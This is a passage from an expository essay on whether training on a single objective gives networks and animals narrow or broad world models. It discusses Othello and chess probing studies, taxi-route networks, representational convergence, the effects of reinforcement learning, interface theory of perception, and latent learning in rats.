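Memorization can't explain the last row. Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and retrained the network. It still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time in ordinary games. The network also used its representation of the board. In the editing experiment described earlier, its predictions after the edit averaged 0.12 errors when checked against the legal moves on the edited board, compared with 2.68 for its predictions before the edit.

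These probes were small neural networks, because linear ones had error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. The network plays both sides, and it encodes each disc as "mine" or "yours" instead. A researcher who had tried only linear probes for black and white might have concluded that the network hardly represented the board.

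The difference between expert and random games started the dispute about the "win" button. On one reading, a network that predicts good moves can manage with a poorer model of the board. Nanda points out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that a model of the board uses a lot of the network's capacity, since it seems to take up about 128 of the 512 dimensions in the main stream of activity. Rules of thumb that need less capacity might do almost as well when the goal isn't simply to play legally.

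However, playing well seems to require knowing at least as much of the board as playing legally does. Li and colleagues measured how much each square affected a network's prediction of a move. In the network trained on random games, usually only the squares that made the move legal mattered, but in the one trained on expert games, many other squares did too.

A simpler explanation is that the random set contained almost 180 times as many games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tested this by training a network on 16 million human chess games. A linear probe on the trained network identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for a probe on an untrained network. When Karvonen deleted a piece from the network's internal representation of the board, 92% of its moves were legal on the edited board,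 up from 40.5% without the deletion. So a network can learn the board from human games if there are enough of them.

They also led the network to encode the players' skill, which random games couldn't do because they involve no skill. A probe could tell weak players from strong ones with 90.5% accuracy, against 69.3% for an untrained network. Encoding skill helps the network predict the players' next moves.

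*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) compared networks trained on 20,000 expert games with networks trained on 20,000 random ones. A network of the same type as Othello-GPT predicted illegal moves 17.7% of the time after training on expert games and 26.8% after training on random ones. Six other types of network showed the same pattern. Each network was tested on the kind of game it was trained on, so expert games may have been easier to predict. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that networks learn less about the rules from expert games than from the same number of random ones.

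### Good routes from a bad map

Another disadvantage of expert games is that they cover fewer situations. Good Othello players never enter most of the positions that random play reaches. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of coverage with taxi routes in Manhattan. They trained networks to give turn-by-turn directions between two intersections, some on shortest paths and others on random walks through the streets.

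Nearly all the turns made by the network trained on shortest paths were legal, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible, and a linear probe could read its current intersection with 91% accuracy. These results suggested that it had learned the city's layout. Vafa and colleagues then tested whether it allowed the same continuations after routes to the same place and different ones after routes to different places, as an accurate map would. The shortest-path network recovered only 20% of the continuations that should distinguish one place from another, whereas the network trained on random walks recovered all of them. Both did badly on routes to the same place, where the shortest-path network scored 10% and the random-walk network 50%.

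The low score for distinguishing places is ambiguous, because a network trained on shortest paths should give a legal detour almost no probability. It might encode both that a street exists and that the routes in its training data would not use it. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) describes the same problem in chess, where next-move prediction gives a network trained on good games no way to tell illegal moves from bad ones.

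A better test is to force the network onto a detour and see whether it still reaches its destination. The network trained on shortest paths completed 69% of its routes when Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, and 8% when they replaced 10%. The network trained on random walks still completed 97% with half its turns replaced. It had about 30 times as many training routes, but that probably doesn't fully explain the difference. A third network, trained on over ten times as many routes as the first, all close to the shortest, did no better on detours.

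The two Othello networks differed in the same way. After forced detours, the network trained on random games kept playing almost perfectly, while the one trained on expert games failed immediately.

Balogh and Jelasity looked for similar failures in chess by playing against 24 networks. Their strongest opponent always chose the legal move that made an illegal reply most likely. It provoked an illegal move from every network in at least some games, so none had fully learned the rules. But networks trained on good games often did better than those trained on random ones. With 500,000 training games each, even an opponent that moved at random provoked an illegal reply in 82% of games after training on expert games and 95% after training on random games.

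These games began from positions in each network's own training data. Balogh and Jelasity also started games from positions reached by 60 random moves. Against the network trained on 16 million human games, their strongest opponent's success rate then rose from just under 40% to 86%. This network's model was therefore narrow mainly in that it failed in unfamiliar situations. A probe could usually still read the position, so the model had not left out a feature of the board.

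When a different opponent led this network to make an illegal move, the board recovered by the probe usually showed that the move was illegal, so the network encoded the relevant information but didn't use it. Karvonen's edits, by contrast, did change a similar network's moves. The results may differ because Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, while Karvonen's probes were most accurate in earlier ones. Huang and Chang's shape-counting network also kept information in its final layers that it no longer used there.

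Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in general-purpose language models. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it judged further clues the same way only 21% of the time. Current models are much more capable, so the figure may be out of date, but it shows that a system can do very well at a task without having a consistent model of it.

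### Do broadly trained networks agree?

If prediction involves enough tasks, perhaps only one kind of representation can handle all of them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks with different designs, data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One reason it gives is the *multitask scaling hypothesis*, which holds that every training example and every task constrains the representation, so far fewer representations would work for a network trained on many tasks than for one trained on a single easy task.

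To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues give both the same items and find each item's nearest neighbours in each network's activity. The more neighbours the networks have in common, the more aligned they are. Among 78 image networks, those that succeeded at more tasks were more aligned with each other. Language models that predicted text better were also more aligned with image networks, although the language models received captions and the image networks received pictures. When an image network trained on captions was trained further on a single classification task, its alignment with language models fell. We would expect this last result if a narrow objective can undo some of the effect of a broad one.

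*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) objects that larger networks can look more alike by chance. Some measures of similarity rise with the number of units in a layer, even when two networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks have more chances to match by luck.

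Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items, for instance by pairing each picture with the wrong caption, and measuring how much similarity remained. After this correction, the trend towards similar overall structure largely disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best match over many layers can itself remove the trend, so they consider overall convergence an open question.

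Others doubt that the hypothesis is clear enough to test. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the networks converge to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a probability distribution over events in the world, which is what Huh and colleagues mean by reality, isn't the sort of thing a representation could converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the agreement may be spurious correlation and suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis would need to consider what a representation is for.

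Agreement between models is weak evidence that their world models are broad. Two foraging robots that detected only food would agree perfectly about which patches were alike. Huh and colleagues accept a related limit, that different senses may capture different information. For example, touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

### Maps of cities, and an island nobody mentioned

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* tests the multitask argument in a setting where the true world is known. It used the positions of 5,075 real cities and seven kinds of question about them, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The networks saw city codes and answers but not coordinates. A linear probe could recover the coordinates from most networks trained on one kind of question, so one task was often enough for a network to learn a map. This is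 less surprising given that distances and angles depend on where the cities are.

Networks trained on several tasks were more alike even when they had no tasks in common. A standard measure of similarity rose to about 0.85 when each network was trained on two or three tasks. *Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence*, a related version of the study, reports that every network had the map, but that training on several tasks strengthened it until it dominated the network's activity.

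The next experiment tested whether a network stores facts in a form that other tasks can use. A network that had learned all seven tasks was then trained on 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis. These cities appeared in only one kind of question, mixed with the original data so that the network wouldn't forget the old cities. Training on angle questions made the network better at every kind of question about Atlantis, but after training on distance questions, it could answer only distance questions about Atlantis.

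Distances to a few known cities are enough to locate a new one, so the training data contained what the other tasks needed. The network also already had a map on which to put the new cities, but it learned them in a way that helped only with the task it was training on. The paper suggests two possible reasons. The map may be *fractured*, an idea from Kumar and colleagues (2025), so that what looks like one map is several disconnected pieces. Or the map may be sound, but the training algorithm fails to update it correctly.

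This matters for the narrow claim because broad training on the seven tasks gave the network a general map of the original cities without giving it a general habit of storing new facts for later use. Experiments on latent learning look for that habit in rats.

### What reinforcement learning does to a broad model

Developers usually follow pretraining with other kinds of training, including reinforcement learning. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, and a program rewards correct answers. Unlike an agent trained from scratch on a single reward, the model already knows a great deal when this training begins. The reward might remove some of that knowledge, leave it unused or add to it.

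In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as reinforcement learning went on. The original model already sometimes generated the solutions that the trained models produced. The researchers concluded that the original model limits what the six training methods they studied can achieve. *Distillation*, in which a model learns from a stronger model's output, could add new ways of reasoning.

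Training can raise a model's average success rate while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 5%. With 100 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both, since its chance of solving B at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If training then raises its success rate on A to 90% but lowers its rate on B to 0.01%, its average over single attempts rises from 17.5% to 45%, but its chance of solving B in 100 attempts falls to about 1%.

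The model may still contain all the knowledge needed to solve B. Perhaps the solution begins with an unusual step, and training has made the model favour more reliable first steps. It might still recognise a correct solution to B as easily as before, or finish one if given the first line. A narrower range of outputs is therefore not evidence of a narrower world model unless some other test shows that the knowledge has been lost.

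Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning has to narrow a model's range. *Capsule Lens* (2026) describes the findings as seemingly contradictory. Some studies find that reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing solutions more likely, or even shrinks its range. Others find that it encourages correct reasoning and that longer training extends a model's abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, in reply to Yue and colleagues, that a suitable sequence of problems can take a model beyond its starting point. The limit that Yue and colleagues found may therefore come from particular training methods rather than from reward itself.

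Studies of models' internal activity give more direct evidence about their knowledge. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared the internal features of language models before and after further training. It scored each feature from 0 (present only in the original model) to 1 (present only in the trained model). After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, many features scored close to 1 and a considerable number close to 0, which means the model had gained many features and suppressed or lost others. After reinforcement learning, very few features scored near either extreme. On this evidence, supervised fine-tuning changed the models' representations much more than reinforcement learning did.

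Other models hardly changed. A preliminary experiment in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared models with versions that had received only reinforcement learning. On a set of safety-related prompts, the cosine similarity between their internal activity before and after training was at least 0.9998, where 1 means identical in direction. For models trained by distillation, it was between 0.79 and 0.96. The paper warns against drawing conclusions about reinforcement learning in general, because these models changed too little to show what happens when it changes a model more.

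We might expect a small change, given the difference in signal. A million win-or-lose episodes provide at most a million bits, while a million texts of 1,000 tokens, at 3 bits per token, provide 3 billion bits. The prediction that an optimised agent will eventually lose irrelevant facts applies to much longer training, or to a model too small to keep them.

New knowledge may be harder to detect than lost knowledge. A researcher can check whether a known feature of the original model survives, but a tool fitted to that model may be unable to describe a feature that appears later. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) makes this criticism of an earlier method, which was poorly suited to finding really new features because it made the list of features for each stage of training by updating the previous list.

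## Perception and knowledge in creatures with one need or several

Natural selection favors animals by a single measure, the number of descendants they leave, so evolution resembles training on a scalar objective. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that evolution therefore shapes perception to be useful, and that useful perceptions need not resemble reality. His *interface theory* compares perception to a computer desktop, whose icons help us use the machine by hiding how it works. *The Interface Theory of Perception* makes the strongest version of this claim, that accurate perceptions are "never more fit" than equally complex ones tuned to fitness.

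### A frog choosing a pool

In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) explain the theory with a frog that lays its eggs in brackish pools. The eggs die if the water is too salty or not salty enough. Suppose salinity has five levels, from 1 (fresh) to 5 (very salty), and 0, 5, 10, 5 and 0 eggs hatch at them, respectively. The frog's senses can sort pools into only three categories.

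If the categories follow the payoff, the frog sees level 3 as good, levels 2 and 4 as fair, and levels 1 and 5 as bad, so it can't tell too little salt from too much. The categories could instead follow the order of salinity, for instance with level 1 on its own, 2 grouped with 3, and 4 grouped with 5.

Suppose the frog chooses between two pools of different salinity, with every pair equally likely. With payoff-based categories, it always picks the better pool and averages 6.5 hatchlings. With the ordered categories, it averages 6.0, and no other set of three ordered categories does better. Natural selection would therefore favour payoff-based categories, even though a frog that uses them cannot tell fresh water from brine.

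Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010), in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, simulated a larger version of this choice. Pairs of organisms competed for three territories, each with between 1 and 100 units of a resource, and the payoff peaked at 50 units. One kind of organism saw the exact quantity, and the other two kinds had three categories each, either ordered by quantity or based on payoff. The table gives their average payoffs against an opponent with payoff-based categories:

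| What the organism perceives | Information is free | Exact perception costs 10% of its payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quantity | 64.5 | 58.0 |
| Three ordered categories | 59.1 | 58.7 |
| Three payoff-based categories | 61.8 | 61.4 |

Exact perception had the highest payoff when gathering information didn't reduce that payoff. But perception that used payoff-based categories drove it to extinction once gathering information used up more than about 4.3% of exact perception's payoff. This threshold fell to 2.8% with 30 territories, and to 0.5% with 30 resources in each territory.

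These thresholds depend heavily on how Mark and colleagues calculated the cost of perception, which covered both seeing quantities and knowing what each was worth. By their formula, about three-quarters of the cost of exact perception in the basic game came from storing a separate payoff for each of the 100 quantities. An animal that remembered only where the payoff peaked and how quickly it fell away would avoid most of this storage cost.

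The fairer comparison is between the two organisms with three categories, since the same penalty applied to both. The one with payoff-based categories won by about 5%. In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez rebuilt the model with four categories and found a much larger gap, 0.67 against 0.48. But organisms in that version always had to prefer the highest category, so one with ordered categories chose black, worthless bananas over fairly nutritious ones. The ordered organisms in the 2010 simulation could prefer their middle category.

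Mark and colleagues drew a cautious conclusion, that selection can drive accurate perception to extinction, not that it always does.

### What the theorem compares

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues make a more general argument in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2017). They compare two strategies for choosing between territories using the same sensory information. The "Truth" strategy works out the most probable state of each territory and picks the territory whose most probable state has the highest payoff. The "Fitness-only" strategy averages each territory's payoff over all possible states, weighted by their probability, and picks the territory with the highest average. The published version (2020) proves that the Fitness-only strategy does consistently better.

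Suppose the frog sees a murky pool and a clear one. The murky pool has a 40% chance of being at level 3, a 30% chance of being at level 1 and a 30% chance of being at level 5. The clear pool is definitely at level 2. With the Truth strategy, the frog treats the murky pool as level 3, expects 10 hatchlings and lays there, but averages only 4. With the Fitness-only strategy, it calculates that average and chooses the clear pool, where it gets 5.

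The Truth strategy does badly in this example because it ignores uncertainty and uses only the most probable state of the world. The Fitness-only strategy, as Prakash and colleagues define it, uses the whole probability distribution over states, which contains more information. Wentworth's ideal agent chooses in the same way and has to store a model to do so. An animal might instead inherit the average fitness values and know nothing about the states used to calculate them. The theorem is consistent with both possibilities, so it doesn't show that an agent using the winning strategy knows less about the world.

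The theorem also concerns one goal at a time. Prakash and colleagues point out that fitness depends on the world, the organism, its condition (such as hungry or full) and the type of action (such as feeding or mating), but they then hold everything except the world fixed.

### Giving the frog a second goal

Berke and colleagues continue their example by making the frog hungry. It eats fly larvae, and the most nutritious larvae live in fresh water. Suppose a meal is worth 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 at the five levels of salinity. The payoff-based categories that worked so well for laying eggs are now useless, because the average meal is worth 4 in all three of them:

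| Categories | Average when laying eggs | Average when feeding | Overall, if the frog does each half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3; 2 or 4; 1 or 5 (payoff-based) | 6.5 | 4.0 | 5.25 |
| 1; 2 or 3; 4 or 5 (ordered) | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.9 |

There are 25 ways to sort five levels into three categories, and none of them scores above 5.9 overall. The frog now does best with categories that follow the actual order of salinity, although natural selection still acts only on its payoffs.

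The argument's first premise is that perception serves several largely independent goals, and its second is that perception can't change to suit the goal of the moment. The frog may act differently when hungry, but the pools must look the same to it. As evidence from human vision, Berke and colleagues cite illusions in which two equal lines still look unequal after you measure them. They accept that the second premise is controversial and make their argument conditional on it.

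Berke and colleagues tested the argument by simulating evolution. The world contained 11 quantities of a resource, and each organism had a fixed mapping that made every quantity look either red or green. They counted a mapping as *veridical*, or true to the world, if the quantities that looked red were all larger, or all smaller, than those that looked green. Only about 1% of the possible mappings are veridical.

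In each generation, 1,000 organisms made 100 choices among resources. Before each choice, the simulation picked a payoff function, which the organism knew, and the organism took a resource of whichever colour was worth more on average. Organisms then reproduced in proportion to their total payoff, with occasional mutations. Berke and colleagues ran this for 1,500 generations, 1,000 times for each number of payoff functions:

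| Number of payoff functions | Runs in which the most common mapping was veridical |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | more than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

Berke and colleagues needed so many functions because they drew them at random, and many were alike. In a second set of simulations, they used only two functions and varied how much they overlapped. Veridical mappings dominated in 10% of runs when the overlap was over 99%, in 91% when it was about 50%, and in 100% when it was about 10%. Two sufficiently different goals therefore favored veridical mappings more than a hundred similar ones did. This fits the theorem of Vafidis and colleagues about networks, in which only independent tasks count.

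However, perception that is "veridical" in this sense can still be far from broad. With 2,000 functions, most organisms came to see the lowest five or six of the 11 quantities in one colour and the rest in the other. A typical payoff-based mapping puts the five middle quantities in one colour and the six extreme ones in the other. Both mappings give the organism about one bit of information. Extra goals changed which quantities shared a colour, but they couldn't have given the organism more information because it had only two colours.

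The result also depends on the goals having smooth payoff functions in common, meaning that for each goal, neighbouring quantities were worth similar amounts. Berke and colleagues expect that if payoffs varied erratically from one quantity to the next, selection wouldn't favour ordered mappings at all.

### Which distinctions selection preserves

Berke and colleagues relied on simulation, but Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, proves a general result about fixed perception. It measures how differently the organism's tasks treat two states of the world, w₁ and w₂:

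σ²(w₁, w₂) = E[(f(w₁) − f(w₂))²].

Here f(w) is the value of state w for task f, and E is the average over tasks, weighted by how often they arise or how much they matter. For levels 1 and 5, σ² is zero when the frog only lays eggs and rises to ½ × 0² + ½ × 8² = 32 when it feeds half the time.

Dalla Riva then scores a mapping by how accurately the organism can estimate payoffs from what it perceives. If the organism has enough categories, a mapping is optimal exactly when it merges only states for which σ² is zero. Such a mapping keeps every distinction that matters for some task and may lose all the others, a property Dalla Riva calls *ecological veridicality*. Adding a task can never reduce the number of distinctions the organism needs. If the organism has too few categories, the best mapping favours the distinctions that matter most.

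This resembles Wentworth's theorem about memory, in which an agent has to keep information because it learns its task too late to choose what to store. The organism may know its current goal, but its senses can't adjust to that goal, so they have to serve all its goals.

Evolution may not find the best mapping. In some of Dalla Riva's simulations, organisms had 11 categories for 11 states, so they could have told every state apart. When every difference between states mattered a lot, about 65% of the population did. With smaller differences, about 15% did, and in the other four cases almost none did. Mutations kept merging states that had nearly the same payoffs, and selection was too weak to remove these mutations. Populations that perceived the world less accurately could have lower average error, since the distinctions they had lost hardly affected their payoffs.

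Martínez reaches a similar conclusion with an argument that doesn't require 2,000 goals. In Hoffman's model, a single cue determines how useful a resource is. Martínez instead imagines an animal, inspired by certain bark beetles, with two possible responses to a cue, each better in a different context. The part of the animal that senses the cue has no information about the context, so it can't determine which response would be more useful. The animal does best if that part reports the cue accurately and a later stage, which has the rest of the information, selects the response.

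A change in the environment can have the same effect as a new goal. The Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* imagines an organism whose perception suits a world where a medium quantity is best. If 75 units becomes the right amount, the organism can't distinguish it from 25, which is now far too little. An animal that perceives quantities in ordered categories can learn to prefer a higher one. Angelucci et al., in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, similarly argue that in a changing environment, apparently useless information can increase fitness, up to a point.

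Ordered perception can also help an animal correct a problem. Suppose the frog is in a stream that gets saltier towards the sea. If it perceives only that the water is "bad", it doesn't know which way to swim.

### Similar goals and adjustable senses

The conclusion is weaker if either premise is false. An animal whose goals all depend on the world in the same way effectively has one goal. Berke and colleagues suggest that a dung beetle may have only one use for its ball of dung, in which case interface theory might describe the beetle's perception well.

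Suppose instead that the frog could change its three categories whenever its goal changed. It would average 6.5 with the payoff-based categories when laying eggs and 5.8 with ordered ones when feeding. Its overall average would be 6.15, more than the 5.9 it can get from any fixed set. If its perception could adjust instantly and without any drawback, selection would favour a different distortion for each goal.

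The evidence about people is disputed. Some experiments seemed to show that a heavy backpack makes a hill look steeper, which would mean that what we see depends on what we can easily do. But the effect disappeared when participants were given another explanation for the backpack, so they may have been guessing what the experimenters wanted. Berke and colleagues think similar mistakes explain most such findings, though many researchers disagree. Dalla Riva allows for a middle position, in which an animal that can partly adjust its perception needs fewer distinctions than one that can't adjust it at all.

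Even an animal with many needs might perceive only a collection of separate payoffs if it can perceive along more dimensions than it has tasks. In that case, Berke and colleagues expect each dimension to specialise in one task.

### How Hoffman's side replies

Before Berke's simulations, Hoffman and Singh (2012) saw "no principled reason why" serving more goals should make perception more accurate, but said the question would stay open until someone modelled it in detail. The simulations and Dalla Riva's theorem now supply a reason, at least for fixed perception.

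A defender could also say that an animal with many goals still has an overall payoff function, the average of its payoffs for each goal, and that perception should follow this average. For the frog, the averages at the five levels are 4, 5.5, 7, 3.5 and 0. But a frog that always picked the pool with the highest average would go to level 3 even when it was hungry and level 1 was available. Berke and colleagues reply that usefulness at the moment the animal acts is what matters.

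*Exploring the interface theory of perception*, by Singh, Prakash and Hoffman, gives a more fundamental answer, that space-time and objects are the wrong terms for describing reality. No simulation like the one by Berke and colleagues could refute that. They built an ordered resource into their simulated world, so their finding that perception can evolve to reflect the order doesn't show that our own world contains the quantities we seem to see.

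Worden (2024), in *Three-Dimensional Spatial Cognition*, objects that the theorem covers only very simple actions, such as picking one territory. An animal that reaches, climbs and dodges has to make many fine adjustments that depend on where things are, and a distorted picture of space would spoil some of them. Worden argues this from what movement requires and doesn't test it by evolving such animals. If the argument is right, a single need could be enough for accurate perception of space, as long as the animal has to move skilfully to satisfy it.

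### Rats that learn without a reward

A frog that can see the difference between two pools may still not remember where they are. Psychologists began testing decades ago for *latent learning*, in which animals learn things they have no present use for. Tolman and Honzik (1930), in *Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats*, ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with many wrong turns. One group always found food at the end and made steadily fewer errors. Another never found any and improved only a little. A third group found food only from the eleventh day on. Its errors then fell almost at once to about the level of the first group.

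The third group had evidently learned a good deal about the maze before the food arrived, but a researcher who judged their knowledge by their behaviour on the tenth day would have thought they knew hardly more than the rats that never found food.

But this is only a partial counterexample to the claim that a single objective produces a narrow world model. The rats were hungry throughout, so they might expect to need a route through the maze. Their ancestors also had to find food in places where there was none the day before. Evolution may have favoured a general habit of exploring and remembering because it is usually useful later. In that case, the rats' broad learning served the objective that had shaped them, even though no reward in the maze encouraged it.

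### Do thirsty rats learn where the food is?

A sharper test gives an animal one need and exposes it to something that would satisfy another. Spence and Lippitt (1946), in *An Experimental Test of the Sign-Gestalt Theory of Trial and Error Learning*, trained thirsty rats in a Y-shaped maze with water at the end of one arm and food at the end of the other. The rats had eaten their fill, so they had no use for the food they came across. Later the experimenters made them hungry instead of thirsty. If the rats had learned where the food was, they should have gone straight to it, but they kept going to the arm that used to have water. Kendler (1947), in *An Investigation of Latent Learning in a T-Maze*, got a similar negative result.

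An earlier experiment by Spence and Lippitt, which Tolman describes in *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948), came out differently. The rats were neither hungry nor thirsty during training, and ran the maze because they got to join other rats in a cage afterwards. When the experimenters then made some of them hungry and others thirsty, each group tended to choose the correct arm on the first trial. In *A Critical Review of Latent Learning and Related Experiments*, Thistlethwaite (1951) found both positive and negative results in the wider literature.

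The two experiments by Spence and Lippitt are hard to reconcile with a simple version of either claim. Rats with no pressing need seem to have learned more about the maze than rats with one. Perhaps strong thirst narrows what a rat notices, as Tolman believed.

The negative results are also hard to interpret. A rat that has run to the water arm dozens of times has a strong habit, and might follow it even if it knows where the food is. It may also not distinguish hunger from thirst well enough to realise it should change arms. A choice between two arms can't show whether the rat knows where the food is but doesn't use that knowledge, or never learned the location. Positive results are easier to interpret, because a rat could hardly prefer the correct arm on the first trial with a need it didn't have in training unless it had learned what was there.

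### A need the animal has never felt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested what happens when an animal acquires a new need. Whenever one lever appeared, they squirted an intensely salty solution into a rat's mouth. The rats found it disgusting and learned to shrink from the lever. Another lever was paired with sugar water, and the rats learned to approach it.

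The experimenters then used drugs to give the rats a sodium deficiency, which none of them had experienced before. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it about as eagerly as the sugar lever. They had not yet tasted the salt again, so they could not have learned that they would now like it.

If a rat had stored only a score for the lever, as an ordinary Q-learning agent does, the score would still have been negative, and the rat would have stayed away until new experience changed the score. The rat must have stored that the lever predicted salt, which it could then re-evaluate. This is the same as the difference between a frog that perceives "bad" and one that perceives "very salty".

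The experiment shows that the rats remembered more than avoiding the lever required. To avoid it, a rat only needed to know that something unpleasant followed. The experiment doesn't show that rats learn about things irrelevant to all their needs, because the salt was very unpleasant and they had good reason to learn what predicted it. Rats may also be unusually well prepared for this case, since a wild animal that runs short of salt needs to find some quickly.

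### Artificial agents with needs

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Integrating Reward Collection and Physiological Stability*, turn bodily needs into a reward. Their agent has several internal variables, such as hydration and temperature, each with a target. Its *drive*, D, measures how far the variables are from their targets overall, and its reward is the reduction in drive from one step to the next:

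r_t = D(H_t) − D(H_{t+1}),

where H_t is the list of internal levels at time t.

For example, suppose the drive D is the straight-line distance from the targets, and an agent is short of 4 units of food and 3 of water. Its drive is √(4² + 3²) = 5. If it drinks 3 units of water, its drive falls to 4, so it earns a reward of 1. If it weren't hungry, the same drink would reduce its drive from 3 to 0 and earn a reward of 3. The value of water therefore depends on hunger as well as thirst, and an agent that tracked only its water level couldn't predict its reward.

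Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent maximising this reward also keeps its body as stable as it can. Adding up the discounted rewards gives

Σ γ^t r_t = D(H_0) − (1 − γ) Σ γ^(t−1) D(H_t),

where the first sum starts at t = 0 and the second at t = 1. The starting drive D(H_0) is fixed, so the only way to increase the total is to reduce the discounted sum of later drives. (This needs γ to be less than 1. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final one, and it makes no difference how uncomfortable the agent is in between.)

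The model was used to explain animal behaviour, such as responses that prevent a disturbance. An agent that responds this way must have learned which signals come before the disturbance. But the explanation doesn't cover how much else the agent represents.

*Having Multiple Selves Helps Learning Agents Explore and Adapt in Complex Changing Worlds* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2023) compares two designs for agents with needs of this kind. In one, a single learner received a combined reward for all its needs. In the other, each need had its own learner, or module, and the agent chose actions by combining the modules' preferences. The modular agents explored without added randomness, because whichever need was most urgent could lead them somewhere new. They also coped better when the environment changed, and they kept their internal variables closer to target as the number of needs grew.

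The main measure was how well the agents stayed near their targets, and an agent can improve at this without knowing about more of the world. Exploration alone might explain much of the modular agents' advantage, since an agent that visits more places has better information about where things are. Dulberg and colleagues also credit the modular design with representing the task more efficiently, but a more efficient representation need not cover more of the world. A module that handles only water can ignore everything that doesn't affect water, so each module may represent less than the single learner does, even if the modules together represent just as much. A researcher could test this by probing both designs for the same list of features, including some that affect none of the needs.

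## Whether scarce resources broaden or narrow a world model

Resources can be scarce in an agent's environment or in the agent itself. If food is rare, patchy or contested, an agent that knows more about its surroundings may find more of it, so scarce food seems to broaden a world model. An agent short of memory, energy or computing power can't know as much, so this kind of scarcity seems to narrow the model. There are exceptions to both.

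### Food that runs out

Suppose the foraging robot gathers food from patches that it gradually depletes. After t hours on a patch it has collected 6√t units, so the first hour yields 6 units and the fourth about 1.6. Driving to the next patch takes 4 hours. Under the standard rule, the *marginal value theorem*, a forager should leave a patch when its rate of intake there falls to its average rate for the whole environment, including travel time (Hills, Todd and colleagues, *Exploration versus exploitation in space, mind, and society*).

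Here the robot should stay for 4 hours. By then it has collected 12 units in 8 hours of driving and gathering, an average of 1.5 per hour, and the patch is also yielding 1.5 per hour. If the next patch were 9 hours away, the robot should stay for 9 hours. Real foragers also tend to stay longer in poorer environments.

The theorem assumes a forager with perfect knowledge, but its rule uses only one fact about the world beyond the patch, the average rate of intake. The robot could estimate this rate from its own past harvests, without a map. If a patch never runs out, the robot needs even less information. Hills and colleagues say that a forager should stay forever once it has found the best type of patch, as trap-building spiders do when they settle on a permanent site after sampling several.

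Some foragers find food without a map when patches have no clear edges. A bumblebee searches nearby after finding food and more widely as it finds food less often. So scarce food doesn't by itself require a broad world model.

A model helps if something predicts where or when food will appear. Hills and colleagues give the example of someone baking a cake, who with a model of baking can wait until the cake could be ready instead of checking at any time. Similarly, a robot that knew how fast each patch regrew could time its return. Animals seem to use such models. When a rat pauses at a junction and looks back and forth, activity in its hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, encodes the options ahead. *Foraging in Mind* argues that searching one's memory also requires something like a map.

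### When information is worth having

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed a more general idea, the *environmental complexity thesis*, which holds that cognition exists to help an agent deal with a complex environment (Godfrey-Smith, 1996, *Naturalism and teleology*). Complexity isn't the same as scarcity, since a field that always has the same small amount of food in the same place is poor but simple. Seth defends a version of the thesis that emphasises variability.

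Bacteria provide some supporting evidence. *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition* reports that microbiologists already take the number of signalling proteins in a bacterium's genome as a sign of how complex its surroundings are. But Lyon cautions that the number isn't always a reliable guide to how complex the bacterium's behaviour is.

Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, calculate when an animal should track its environment at all. Their example is a jellyfish that can either swim hard all the time, in case a predator is near, or use touch to decide when to flee. Using touch is better if

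F(1 − p)(1 − f) − Mpm > c.

Here p is the chance that a predator is near, F is the loss from fleeing needlessly, and M is the loss from missing a predator. The sense of touch gives false alarms at rate f and misses predators at rate m, and maintaining it causes a loss of c.

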